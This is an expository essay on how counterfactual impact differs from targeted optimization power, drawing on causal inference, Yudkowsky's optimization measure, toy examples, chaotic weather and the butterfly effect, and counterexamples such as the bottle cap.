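# When counterfactual impact and targeted optimization come apart

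## Impact, targets and optimization power: the basic definitions

A system has counterfactual impact to the extent that things turn out differently because of it. It optimizes toward a target to the extent that it pushes outcomes into a particular class that an observer could have named beforehand. Both definitions apply to almost any kind of system, including a person, a company, a thermostat, a storm or a computer program.

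Counterfactual impact and targeted optimization often go together. A strong chess program that takes over a losing game and wins it changes the result and reaches a kind of position that random moves would almost never reach. But a landslide can bury a valley without steering toward anything. And a pilot who lands a plane that the autopilot would have landed just as well hits a very small target, the runway, while changing almost nothing.

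Statisticians have studied counterfactual impact for about a century, under the name of causal inference. The literature on targeted optimization is newer and smaller. Much of it is by people who worry about advanced AI, and they usually start with a measure from 2008.

### Outcomes, rankings and baselines

An *outcome* is the state that the world, or the part of it under study, ends up in. Its description can be as coarse as "the patient lived" or as fine as the position of every molecule in a room, and whoever measures it has to choose the level of detail. The description should leave out the system whose impact is being measured. Otherwise every object would have an impact just by existing, since a world with a teapot differs from a world without one.

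A *ranking* puts outcomes in order. A *target* is either a ranking or a set of outcomes at the top of one, and someone must name it before seeing the result. A higher-ranked outcome need not be good for anybody. For example, the natural ranking for a refrigerator puts cold above warm, and for a virus it puts many copies above few.

Answering either question also requires a *baseline*, a case to compare with the actual one. The obvious choice is to remove the system and keep the rest of the world the same. Another is to keep the system's materials but scramble their arrangement, which separates the effects of how the parts fit together from the effects of properties such as weight, heat or toxicity. A third is to leave the system intact and in place but have it do nothing, which is called the "null action".

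These baselines can give different impacts for the same object. A scarecrow never does anything, so its impact is zero compared with the null action. Its impact is large compared with removal, because crows would land in the field without it. Its impact may be smaller at first compared with scrambling, because the resulting heap of straw and sticks might keep the crows off for a day or two.

Statisticians know this problem from medicine. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) lists among the field's standard assumptions that a treatment comes in only one version. The usual example of this assumption failing is obesity as a cause of heart disease. A person can be thinner because of exercise, surgery or cancer, and each affects the heart differently, so "the effect of obesity" has no single value. "The world without the system" can be ambiguous in the same way. If the system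 is a large company, the baseline could be a world where the company never existed, or one where it vanishes overnight and leaves its customers stranded. Anyone who reports an impact should say which baseline they used, because the choice can change the number a great deal.

### Pathwise and distributional impact

Suppose someone offers a player $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. The player calls heads, and the coin comes up tails. Wang and colleagues, who borrow the case from a textbook, give two answers to how much difference it made that the player called heads instead of tails. Over the possible flips, the player would win half the time with either call, so the difference is zero. Given that this coin came up tails, the difference is $10,000, because the player would have won by calling tails.

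*Pathwise impact* is how much the outcome of one run differs from the outcome of the same run under the baseline. *Distributional impact* is how much the probabilities of outcomes differ from their probabilities under the baseline. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines "the same run" exactly for systems that can be written as equations with random noise. One keeps every random draw fixed, changes only the thing in question, and recomputes the result. In the paper's example, a drug helps patients on average, with an average effect of 0.5, but harms one particular patient when that patient's random draws are held fixed.

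Researchers in causal inference reserve the word "counterfactual" for the pathwise question and call the distributional one "interventional". Both questions compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, so both concern counterfactual impact in the broad sense. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places them on separate rungs of a "ladder of causation". *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" as an example of the distributional question and "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" as an example of the pathwise one. The paper also proves that data from one rung are almost always not enough to answer the questions on the rungs above it.

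Anyone who can run the world many times, with the system and without it, can estimate distributional impact by counting how often each result occurs. Pathwise impact depends on both results of a single run, and nobody observes both. Wang and colleagues point out that even a randomized trial does not recover how the two results go together in individual cases, so a claim about pathwise impact always rests on a model of the mechanism. That model is available for a simulation, where one can replay the random draws, but not for an economy.

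*Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two drugs that produce the same distribution of outcomes, though only one kills patients who would have lived without treatment. Half of all untreated patients survive. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. The risky drug cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction, so 80% survive with it too. The allergy is independent of patients' natural resistance to the disease, so half of those the risky drug kills, or 10% of everyone who takes it, would have survived untreated.

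To put a number on distributional impact, let P(x) be the probability of outcome x with the system and Q(x) its probability under the baseline. The *total variation distance* between them is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all outcomes x.

D is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, which is often quicker to compute. For both drugs that event is survival, so D is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

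Measuring pathwise impact requires a way to compare two outcomes. The simplest is to count them as either the same or different, and the natural summary is then the share of runs whose outcome the system changes. The mild drug changes the fate of 30% of patients and saves every one of those. The risky drug changes the fate of 50%, since it saves 40% of patients and kills 10%.

The share of runs that a system changes is never below its distributional impact, D, though it can be far above it. This follows from a standard fact about total variation distance. *Discontinuous transition in 2D Potts* (2026), a paper in mathematical physics, includes it in an appendix. If each run with the system is paired with a run under the baseline, in any way that respects the probabilities on both sides, D is the smallest possible share of mismatched pairs. Matching each run with its own baseline twin is one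 such pairing, so its share of mismatches is at least D. The mild drug is exactly at the minimum of 30%, and the risky one is 20 points above it.

Total variation distance is crude because it ignores how much outcomes differ. A room one degree warmer than it would have been and a room on fire both simply count as different outcomes. This does no harm if outcomes are only labels, with no distances between them.

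### Optimization power in bits

The usual measure of how well a system hits a target comes from *Optimization*, a September 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms make a vehicle, and most of those that do make one worse than the Corolla. Shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner, for instance, nearly always leaves a car without working air conditioning. The arrangements at least as good as the Corolla are therefore a tiny fraction of the whole, and how small that fraction is measures how much optimization went into the car.

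The recipe takes a list of possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and the outcome x that actually came about. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as x. Divide by the number of all outcomes. Then take the base-2 logarithm and reverse its sign:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes ranked at least as high as x ÷ number of all outcomes).

The result, in bits, is the *optimization power*. If x is the second best of eight outcomes, the fraction is 2/8 and the power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

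In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the sequel from October 2008, Yudkowsky explains that he uses a logarithm because the numbers involved are so large. Reordering the letters of a book at random until they make a play as good as Shakespeare's, for example, would take far more than a trillion tries. Logarithms also make it easy to combine independent results, because the bits add. A system that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and, independently, a one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a combined target of one in thirty-two (5 bits).

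Counting outcomes gives an arbitrary measure of optimization power when the list of outcomes is arbitrary. Suppose a machine prints a whole number, where smaller numbers rank higher, and it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, this counts as about 33 bits of optimization power. With room for twenty digits, printing 0 counts as about 66 bits, though it is no harder. This happens because the count gives every possible number the same weight, including numbers that nothing would ever have printed.

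*Measuring Optimization Power* already contains the repair. The comparison should be with the probabilities that outcomes have when no optimization is going on. A later version of the formula builds this in. It starts from a default distribution P₀, which gives the probability of each outcome with no optimizer at work, and replaces the count with a sum:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ P₀(x′), summed over all outcomes x′ ranked at least as high as x.

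Two bits now mean that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance by default. The two formulas agree when every outcome is equally likely by default. When a system produces a probability distribution over outcomes, its optimization power is the average of OP(x) over that distribution.

Chance alone gives an average above zero. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that is equally likely to save or destroy the world. Forcing it to "saved" scores exactly 1 bit, but leaving it alone averages half a bit, because it lands on "saved" half the time. With a long ranking of equally likely outcomes, the chance average rises to about 1.44 bits, and only the worst outcome scores zero. An average of a bit or two should therefore be compared with the chance level.

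The ranking must be fixed before the outcome is known, because a ranking written afterwards can make any outcome look optimized. If you flip a fair coin thirty times, the chance of getting the exact sequence that comes up is less than one in a billion, so anyone who then writes a ranking with that sequence on top can credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this case and answers that the hypothesis that a system has certain preferences, at a certain strength, has to shorten the description of future observations by more than the length of the hypothesis itself. A comment under the first essay notes that without some limit on which preferences to consider, one could explain any behavior as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky replies that preferences tend to stay stable for longer than it takes to observe them several times, and that similar things often want similar outcomes. That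 seems right for people and animals, but less obviously right for unfamiliar machines.

Yudkowsky treats highly optimized events as strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter on the October essay objects that this repeats a known mistake with significance tests. If any optimizer in the neighborhood would have reached at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is sound, because the bits give only the probability of doing so well without an optimizer, and judging whether there was one also requires the probability of such a result with one.

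The measure also doesn't reflect how hard a task is. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* compares finding the number that, added to 17, gives 40 with finding settings that make a long logical formula true, a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. If the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at both, their solutions score the same number of bits. Yudkowsky would not call this a flaw, because *Optimization* distinguishes power from intelligence and suggests measuring intelligence as power divided by the resources the system used. Armstrong objects instead that the bits reflect how rare a solution is, not how much better it is than the next best one, so a system could beat the human solution by ten thousand bits and improve on it only trivially.

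Finally, specifying the default distribution requires a judgment that the formula makes look easy. To describe what would happen with no optimizer at work, one has to remove the optimizer from one's picture of the world and leave everything else unchanged, which requires first deciding what counts as part of the optimizer. People also shift this baseline without noticing. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that people give no credit to a solution any human would find obvious, however improbable it would be for a chimpanzee or a random process, because they measure from their own level. He thinks this is one reason people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress.

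### Four systems in a toy world

Everything can be computed exactly in a small artificial world with 1,024 possible outcomes, ranked in advance from 1 (best) to 1,024 (worst). Without the system, every outcome is equally likely. The target is the top four outcomes. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the outcome with rank r is worth 10 − log₂ r bits of optimization power. The best outcome is therefore worth 10 bits, the second 9, the fourth 8, the 512th 1 and the last 0. Impact is measured against what would happen if the system were removed.

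The *scrambler* is a fixed reshuffle that leaves no outcome in place. The simplest one adds 1 to the number that would have come up and sends 1,024 back to 1. Like the coin bet, but on a larger scale, it changes the outcome of every run. But each outcome remains exactly as likely as before, because exactly one original outcome leads to it. The distributional impact is therefore 0, and somebody who saw only the results, even a million of them, could not tell whether the scrambler was on. Its average optimization power is 1.44 bits and it lands in the target 4 times in 1,024, both the same as with no system. Real chaotic systems behave roughly like this.

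The *bomb* always produces outcome 1,024. This raises the outcome's probability from its default of 1/1,024 to 1, so the bomb's distributional impact is 1,023/1,024, or about 0.999, the largest possible in this world. Under the ranking fixed in advance, its optimization power is 0 bits, well below the chance level of 1.44. If the ranking were reversed, the bomb would score 10 bits, the maximum. The reversed ranking is the right one for judging a person who set off the bomb because they wanted outcome 1,024.

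The *steerer* always lands on one of the top four outcomes, each with equal probability. Every run scores at least 8 bits, and the average is 8.85. The target's default probability is 4/1,024, and the steerer raises it to 1, so the distributional impact is 1,020/1,024, or about 0.996.

The steerer's impact is slightly less than the bomb's, so impact barely distinguishes the two. It also can't rise much further, because total variation distance has a maximum of 1, while optimization power, measured in bits, can keep increasing. In a world of about a million outcomes, a steerer that always reached the top four would have at least 18 bits, but its impact would rise only from 0.996 to 0.999996.

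The steerer's impact follows from its reliable optimization power. Suppose a system always achieves at least k bits. Outcomes at least as good as its worst result then have a probability of at most 1/2ᵏ by default, and a probability of 1 with the system present. The distributional impact is therefore at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.996 for 8 bits. So reliable optimization power guarantees impact, provided that both are measured against the same default distribution. The bomb is a counterexample to the converse.

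The proviso matters for the last system, which is the same steerer with an identical *standby backup*, a copy that acts only if the original fails. Removing the steerer changes no run, because the backup produces the same outcome, so the distributional impact is 0. The outcomes still have an optimization power of 8 bits or more, because the default distribution describes a world with no optimizer, and the backup is an optimizer. Removing both copies brings the impact back to 0.996.

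One could make the two numbers agree by also computing the bits against a world that lacks only the original steerer. The default distribution would then contain only the top four outcomes, and the steerer would average 0.85 bits, which is the chance level among four equally likely outcomes. But this would be a strange measure of skill, because a pilot's score would depend on whether another pilot was in the cabin.

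| System | Runs that removal would change | Distributional impact | Chance of hitting the target | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambler | all | 0 | 0.4% | 1.44 bits (same as chance) |
| Bomb | 1,023 in 1,024 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Steerer | at least 1,020 in 1,024 | 0.996 | 100% | 8.85 bits (never under 8) |
| Steerer with standby backup | none | 0 | 100% | 8.85 bits (never under 8) |

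The steerer's entry for changed runs includes "at least" because the number depends on the mechanism. A steerer that intervenes only when the world isn't already heading for the top four changes 1,020 runs in 1,024, the minimum that its distributional impact allows. A steerer that picks one of the four afresh in every run would change a few more.

### What "powerful" refers to

Arguments about dangerous AI rely heavily on the words "power" and "powerful", which could refer to either of two columns in the toy world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad notes that leading versions of the argument appeal to power as an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning something useful for reaching almost any final goal. Power in that sense is a means of reaching targets, but the harm that people fear is a change in the world, and readers easily confuse the two.

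*Optimization* explicitly ties large-scale impact to optimization power. Yudkowsky claims there that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, and that an AI with very little ability to steer the future toward its preferences could not do much of either. The toy bomb is a counterexample to the second claim, taken literally, since it has no steering ability and wrecks the world every time. Yudkowsky presumably means harm that an AI causes by pursuing something, and the claim is plausible for that kind of harm. It doesn't show that a badly built system with a large effect and no aim is safe.

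More recent formal work often uses a model in which impact and targeting cannot differ. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies a "Boltzmann optimizer", which starts from an initial probability distribution and shifts probability toward outcomes that score higher on some value function. At optimizing power 0, the distribution does not change. At power 1, in an example with four states, the two better states gain probability and the other two lose it. At power 10, only the best state gains. As the power grows without limit, the probability of getting anything noticeably short of the maximum goes to zero. In such a model, more power can only move the distribution further from where it started, so impact and targeting rise together, and cases like the scrambler, the bomb and the standby backup do not arise.

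Measures of power divide along similar lines. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyzes how an AI adviser can erode a person's control, argues that a measure of power should capture steering and not luck. It criticizes POWER, a well-known measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, for failing to do this. POWER is the average reward, over many possible reward functions, that an agent could expect if it acted as well as possible. A state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does therefore scores high, even though the agent steers nothing. An older measure, empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to future states, or roughly how many distinguishable futures the agent can choose among. Empowerment doesn't count luck as power, but it has no connection to any reward, so on its own it doesn't show whether people can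 still get what they care about.

In a 2012 post, Armstrong looked for a better measure of optimization power than Yudkowsky's bits and considered using impact directly. He had earlier proposed ways to quantify how little an AI disturbs the status quo, and he suggested that a large deviation on those measures would indicate a strong optimizer. In the toy world, this gives the bomb 0.999, the steerer 0.996, and the steerer with a backup zero. A reader of the post proposed distinguishing optimizers from asteroid strikes by the direction of the change in entropy, or disorder, since an asteroid greatly increases the Earth's entropy and a powerful optimizer could greatly decrease it. Another reader replied that an optimizer might be trying to maximize entropy.

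## Chaotic systems: large influence without a target

The scrambler in the toy world changed every run without changing any probability. Weather behaves in much the same way, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found by accident in 1961. Campbell (2025) recounts in *National Geographic* that Lorenz reran a weather program after rounding one variable from .506127 to .506 and got a completely different forecast.

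Mathematicians call this property *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. Two runs that start almost alike end up far apart, so a single run is hard to predict. Chaotic systems also have a property called *mixing*, which means that many runs end up distributed in the same way whatever the spread of their starting states. This makes the long-run statistics easy to predict.

### The doubling map

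The *doubling map* is one of the simplest systems with both properties. Its state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. So 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In symbols, x becomes 2x mod 1.

Writing the number in binary shows the sensitive dependence. Each doubling moves all the digits one place to the left, and subtracting 1 drops the digit that has passed the binary point. Two starting numbers that share their first 30 digits and have unrelated digits after that are less than 2⁻³⁰ (about one billionth) apart. After 30 steps the shared digits are gone, and the two numbers are unrelated. The map is an *amplifier*, meaning that it turns small differences into large ones, whatever the differences are.

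Now suppose that many runs start at once, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run can arrive at 0.6 only from 0.3 or from 0.8. In the same way, the runs that land in any small interval come from two intervals, each half as wide, which together held the same share of the runs. So an even spread stays even. A bunched spread becomes even too. If all the runs start between 0 and 1/1,024, ten doublings stretch them evenly over the whole range. In general, for a mixing system and any two regions A and B,

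P(in B at time t, given in A at time 0) → P(B) as t grows,

where P(B) is the long-run share of time that the system spends in B.

A made-up tornado shows how the two properties can occur together. Suppose a tornado occurs if the number is below 1/1,024 after 50 steps, and a butterfly's flap adds some irregular amount, smaller than 2⁻³⁰, to the starting number. Fifty doublings multiply that amount by 2⁵⁰, which can carry the final number around the range as many as a million times. Whole laps make no difference, so the flap, like the scrambler, shifts the final number by the leftover fraction of a lap, which is the same in every run. Tornadoes occur in 1 run in 1,024 with or without the flap, but in different runs unless the leftover shift is almost zero. If the butterfly flapped and a tornado followed, there would almost certainly have been no tornado without the flap.

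The flap makes no outcome, including the tornado, more likely than it already was, so its average optimization power is at the chance level under every ranking one could name in advance. The bomb, by contrast, scored 10 bits once the ranking was reversed.

### The butterfly and the tornado

The butterfly comes from the title of *Predictability*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He cautioned that if one flap can do this, so can all the butterfly's other flaps and those of millions of other butterflies. He added that if a flap can help to generate a tornado, "it can equally well be instrumental in preventing a tornado". Lorenz proposed that tiny disturbances may change the order in which weather events occur, but don't change how often they occur.

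The second warning follows from arithmetic. The chance of a tornado with the flap, minus the chance without it, equals the share of runs in which the flap creates a tornado minus the share in which it prevents one. If the two chances are equal, the flap must prevent tornadoes as often as it creates them. Suppose the flap amounts to a fresh draw for an event of probability p. It then creates the event in a fraction p(1 − p) of runs and prevents it in the same fraction. The flap therefore changes the result in half of all runs if p is 1/2, but in only about 0.2% of runs for a 1-in-1,024 tornado.

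Philosophers usually discuss the opposite case, in which two events go together but neither depends on the other. A rooster crows before every sunrise, yet the sun would rise if someone silenced the rooster. The philosopher Brett Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, presents the butterfly as a case of dependence without correlation. "The butterfly flaps" covers a huge number of exact motions, and so does "the butterfly does not flap". Park holds the rest of the atmosphere fixed in its exact state and considers all the exact versions of each. Some versions lead to a tornado weeks later and the others don't. Park pictures two cookies full of sprinkles, where the sprinkles are the versions that lead to a tornado. They are tiny and scattered at random through both cookies, so both contain the same proportion of them:

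P(tornado | flap, background) ≈ P(tornado) ≈ P(tornado | no flap, background).

The tornado still depends on the flap. For Park, an event that happened depends on an earlier one if, had the earlier one not happened, the later one very probably would not have happened either. A tornado is extremely unlikely at any given place and time. If the butterfly had kept still, the weather weeks later would have been a fresh draw, very probably with no tornado there. This is consistent with the equal probabilities, which describe distributional impact across all possible runs. The dependence is a pathwise impact, within one run in which a tornado is already known to have happened.

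This dependence holds only for rare events. The Mojave Desert would probably have been sunny even if the distant past had been different, although Park notes that a few alternative pasts would have led to clouds.

One can object that Park judges the two halves of the dependence by different standards. "If the butterfly flapped, there would be a tornado" counts as true because both things happened, while "If it had not flapped, there would be no tornado" is judged by probability. Judged by probability, the first statement would be false. Park admits that this may feel strange, but replies that we need to look beyond the actual world only when the "if" part is false. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock defines dependence as requiring a raised chance, which makes Park's case impossible. They disagree about which comparison should be called "dependence", but the facts about the weather are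 the same on both views.

The philosopher Barry Loewer has written that a butterfly's flap off the coast of Africa can change the probability of a storm in the Caribbean. Park says this gets chaos wrong, because mixing makes the probability the same whether or not the butterfly flaps. That is correct once enough time has passed. But the equality is only approximate at any finite time, and a few seconds after the flap, the odds of a particular eddy beside the butterfly surely depend on whether it flapped.

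One could defend Loewer's wording by comparing the exact flap that occurred, which in a deterministic world makes the tornado certain, with the broad possibility of not flapping. Park rejects this comparison because it gives implausible results in other cases. If someone rides a motorcycle to work and arrives safely, that exact ride made a safe arrival certain, so the comparison would imply that the motorcycle was safer than the bus.

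Park also disagrees with Loewer about how much to hold fixed. Loewer suggests describing the background only roughly when asking what would have happened. Park imagines a tornado on a planet too far away for the flap to have affected it. Given only a rough description of that planet's air, a tornado there is unlikely, so Loewer's approach implies that the tornado would probably not have occurred without the flap, which is absurd. This is a good reason for pathwise impact to hold everything else fixed.

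### Influence, and whether the flap is a cause

David Lewis, one of the main developers of the counterfactual theory of causation, proposed a different test in *Causation As Influence* (2000), which covers only deterministic laws. In the definition Goh (2020) quotes, one event influences another if a substantial range of slightly different versions of the first would have led to a range of versions of the second, at least some of which differ from one another. One event causes another if it influences it directly or through a chain of influences. Lewis compares this to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part and seeing what else wiggles.

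The flap passes this test easily, because almost any change in how the butterfly flaps would change the weather weeks later. But practically everything else passes too, and Park points out that on Lewis's account, nearly every weather event is causally connected to nearly every weather event in the distant future. The way the weather varies with the flap also follows no pattern that anyone could use.

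Influence does distinguish some cases that probabilities do not. Suppose John sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down in Texas. Neither the sneeze nor the flap changes the tornado's probability, given the exact background. But many versions of the flap would have stopped the tornado, while no version of the sneeze would have. Park concludes that two events can be probabilistically independent either because the later one is insensitive to the earlier one or because it is so sensitive that the effects average out. Distributional impact is zero in both cases, and only pathwise impact distinguishes them.

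The flap is not a cause of the tornado on theories that require causes to raise the probability of their effects. It can be one on Lewis's older theory, from 1973, with small modifications, because the tornado depends on the flap in Park's sense. Park thinks there is no correct answer to whether the flap is a cause. Park's explanation starts from the philosopher James Woodward's view that people use the idea of a cause to find ways to control things. In ordinary life, changing a cause changes its effect in a predictable direction, so nobody has needed to decide whether the predictability is part of what "cause" means or just how people find causes. The tornado depends on the flap, but not in a predictable direction, so ordinary usage doesn't settle the question.

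The flap is useless for control even if one knows exactly how the butterfly moved, because the result also depends on the exact state of everything else. Park cites physicist Michael Berry's calculation for two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe noticeably changes where they collide by the 56th collision. To steer the outcome, someone would have to predict where each tiny nudge leads, and choosing nudges by those predictions would add a selector to the amplifier.

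Park's diagnosis seems right about the word "cause", and it leaves little to argue about. Someone who knows that the flap has a large pathwise impact and no distributional impact learns nothing more about the tornado by deciding whether to call the flap its cause.

### How far ahead real weather is predictable

All of this assumes that the effect of a flap grows. In the baker's map, an example in Park's appendix, it might not. The map's state is a point in a square. One coordinate follows the doubling map, while differences in the other halve at each step. A nudge to the second coordinate alone dies out, even though the system as a whole is mixing. In 1972 Lorenz was unsure about the butterfly's influence for related reasons, though he called the evidence for the atmosphere's instability overwhelming. The influence might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air, and might be unable to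 cross the equator from Brazil to Texas.

Weather may also be harder to forecast than the doubling map. In the doubling map, each halving of the error in the starting number extends the accurate forecast by one step, so with good enough measurements one could forecast any number of steps ahead. Lorenz said that errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, but errors in fine details, such as the positions of clouds, double in hours or less and spread to the large patterns after a day or so. Each further halving of the fine errors would then extend the forecast by less. If each extension were half as long as the one before, the total could never exceed twice the first, however good the measurements became. Many meteorologists now reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this finite limit.

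The usual estimate of the limit for predicting day-to-day weather patterns is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days. They also list later estimates, based on detailed simulations, of about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Lorenz thought that some quantities, such as weekly average temperatures, might be predictable further ahead.

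In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig started groups of forecasts from states that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in present-day measurements. In their most detailed physics-based model, the variance in wind between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours. They then shrank the starting differences step by step in coarser versions of the model and found a predictability limit of about 12 to 13 days, defined as the time the variance takes to reach a quarter of its final level.

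They then ran the same test on six AI weather models, which learn from records of past weather. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some, including Pangu-Weather, showed no rapid early growth, which would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts forever. Others showed rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two of the models, the growth disappeared when the researchers switched from graphics processors to CPUs.

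Vonich and Hakim interpret the AI models differently. They took GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and used the weather that followed each starting time to search for the starting state that would have led to the best forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. They suggest that fast-growing small errors may affect the large weather patterns only weakly, so the atmosphere may be more predictable than the two-week limit implies.

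This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the search used the actual outcome. In the doubling map, one can keep the first 30 digits of a starting number and choose the later ones to produce any sequence of numbers one likes after step 30. Finding a good starting state in hindsight therefore doesn't show that anyone could have found it beforehand, and Vonich and Hakim say they have no way of doing so in real time. Some of the gain is also specific to GraphCast. At four days, the adjusted states cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

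The butterfly effect is probably missing because of the data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained twelve networks of identical design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at wide intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. In networks given everything at every time step, tiny errors grew rapidly, much like the real effect, but forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its version that moves in 24-hour steps makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version does so for only 2.0 days, but small errors grow faster in it. The researchers' explanation is that a network can learn the average effect of small, fast processes without inheriting their errors.

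This undercuts the argument that because successful AI models lack the butterfly effect, the atmosphere lacks it too. The AI models are still chaotic, though. GraphCast's errors double about once a day, even without the fast early growth.

Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts haven't solved the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them and found that errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but that the models don't reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. The evidence about early growth is thin, because at a scale of about 400 kilometers three of the models started with errors that were already as large as they could get, so only the fourth model's errors could have grown, and they didn't.

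No experiment on the atmosphere itself can settle this because, as Lorenz said in 1972, if we disturb the atmosphere, we never learn what it would have done undisturbed. The two-week figure is based on physics-based models, and results from the AI models have so far given no strong reason to abandon it.

### Whether background noise swamps the butterfly

The real atmosphere also receives constant small disturbances from outside, which the doubling map leaves out. *Does butterfly affect?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who works in complexity science, argues that these disturbances make it unreasonable to say that a butterfly can cause a hurricane. The author accepts that the butterfly effect holds in idealized deterministic systems, but argues that in the real world we should compare the whole range of possible outcomes with and without the flap, and that the flap's effect on that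 range will typically be no larger than the background noise.

If the starting state of the doubling map were known exactly and there were no noise, a flap would replace one certain outcome with another, and its distributional impact would be 1, the maximum. With a little noise at each step, the possible outcomes spread over the whole range with or without the flap, so the distributional impact falls to about 0, as the post claims.

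Noise doesn't change pathwise impact. If two runs, at x and y, receive the same random disturbance e at some step, they move to 2x + e and 2y + e, and the gap between them is 2(x − y), as it would be without noise. A commenter makes the same point with a long list of numbers. Changing any one of them from odd to even flips whether the total is odd or even, however many other numbers there are and however random they may be. So "swamps" is misleading, because the other disturbances don't make the flap's effect on a given run any smaller.

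The author takes Pearl's counterfactual analysis to mean averaging over everything else that could have happened. The commenter correctly replies that Pearl would call this averaging interventional rather than counterfactual.

A harder question is whether "the same noise" makes sense. Another commenter says noise is just a name for whatever a modeler doesn't know or can't calculate, in which case it can be kept fixed. But the author mentions quantum noise, and if that is truly random, there may be no fact about how it would have turned out had the butterfly kept still. If new noise were drawn for each rerun, every rerun would end differently, even one in which nothing else had changed, so an object with no effects would appear to have a large pathwise impact. This is the mistake in the example of the distant planet. Park avoids the problem by considering only deterministic systems, and anyone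 who considers other systems has to assume that the random events would have been the same.

The post's main example isn't chaotic. Still water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a speck of dust sets off the freezing. The author says the first speck hardly matters because, in ordinary surroundings, another would have done the same a moment later. That is true, but the water's end state doesn't depend on which speck came first, whereas in a chaotic system a different flap of a butterfly's wings leads to different weather. The commenter who gave the example of odd and even numbers thinks the author is right on another point, that it is arbitrary to credit one number, or one butterfly, when changing any of the numbers would flip the answer.

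## Bombs and bottle caps: predictable effects that nothing steers

A butterfly changes which days have tornadoes but not how often they occur, whereas a bomb makes rubble so much more likely that anyone who knows about the bomb can predict it.

Avalanches and asteroids also have predictable effects that nothing steers. A skier can set off an avalanche, so a small push has a large effect, as in chaotic weather. But almost any push that releases the snow sends it down the same slope, whereas two slightly different flaps of a butterfly's wings lead to unrelated weather.

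This predictability causes some confusion about optimization. The forum post *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* considers the idea that optimizing means pushing the world into improbable states, and asks whether a colliding asteroid does that. Astronomers can predict its path years ahead, so the collision was never improbable to them. But a good enough predictor wouldn't have been surprised by the success of Elon Musk's companies either, so by this reasoning nobody ever optimizes anything.

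The solution is to ask how probable the outcome would have been in the baseline world without the asteroid. One commenter does this and concludes that the asteroid does optimize, because without it there would have been no collision. This correctly describes the asteroid's counterfactual impact, but it makes the asteroid an optimizer only if every large effect counts as a goal. Another commenter reserves the word "optimizer" for things that make decisions aimed at some quantity, which asteroids don't do.

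### The absent-or-scrambled definition

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, criticized a family of definitions that take the first commenter's approach. As Filan restates them in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a system optimizes for a goal if and only if the goal scores higher than it would if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. Filan includes Yudkowsky's optimization power among these definitions.

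The best-known counterexample is a bottle cap, which Filan credits to the researcher Abram Demski. Without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. The cap therefore passes the test for the goal "the water stays in the bottle". But it is only a rigid object, and its designer, not the cap, wanted the water to stay in.

The cap can even score well in bits. Suppose an open bottle in a backpack keeps its water all day one time in 1,024. A cap that always works then scores 10 bits, more than the toy steerer's average of 8.85. Measuring how much a system narrows the future doesn't rule out the cap either. As *Defining optimization* notes, a cap is a tiny change that greatly shrinks the set of states the water can end up in.

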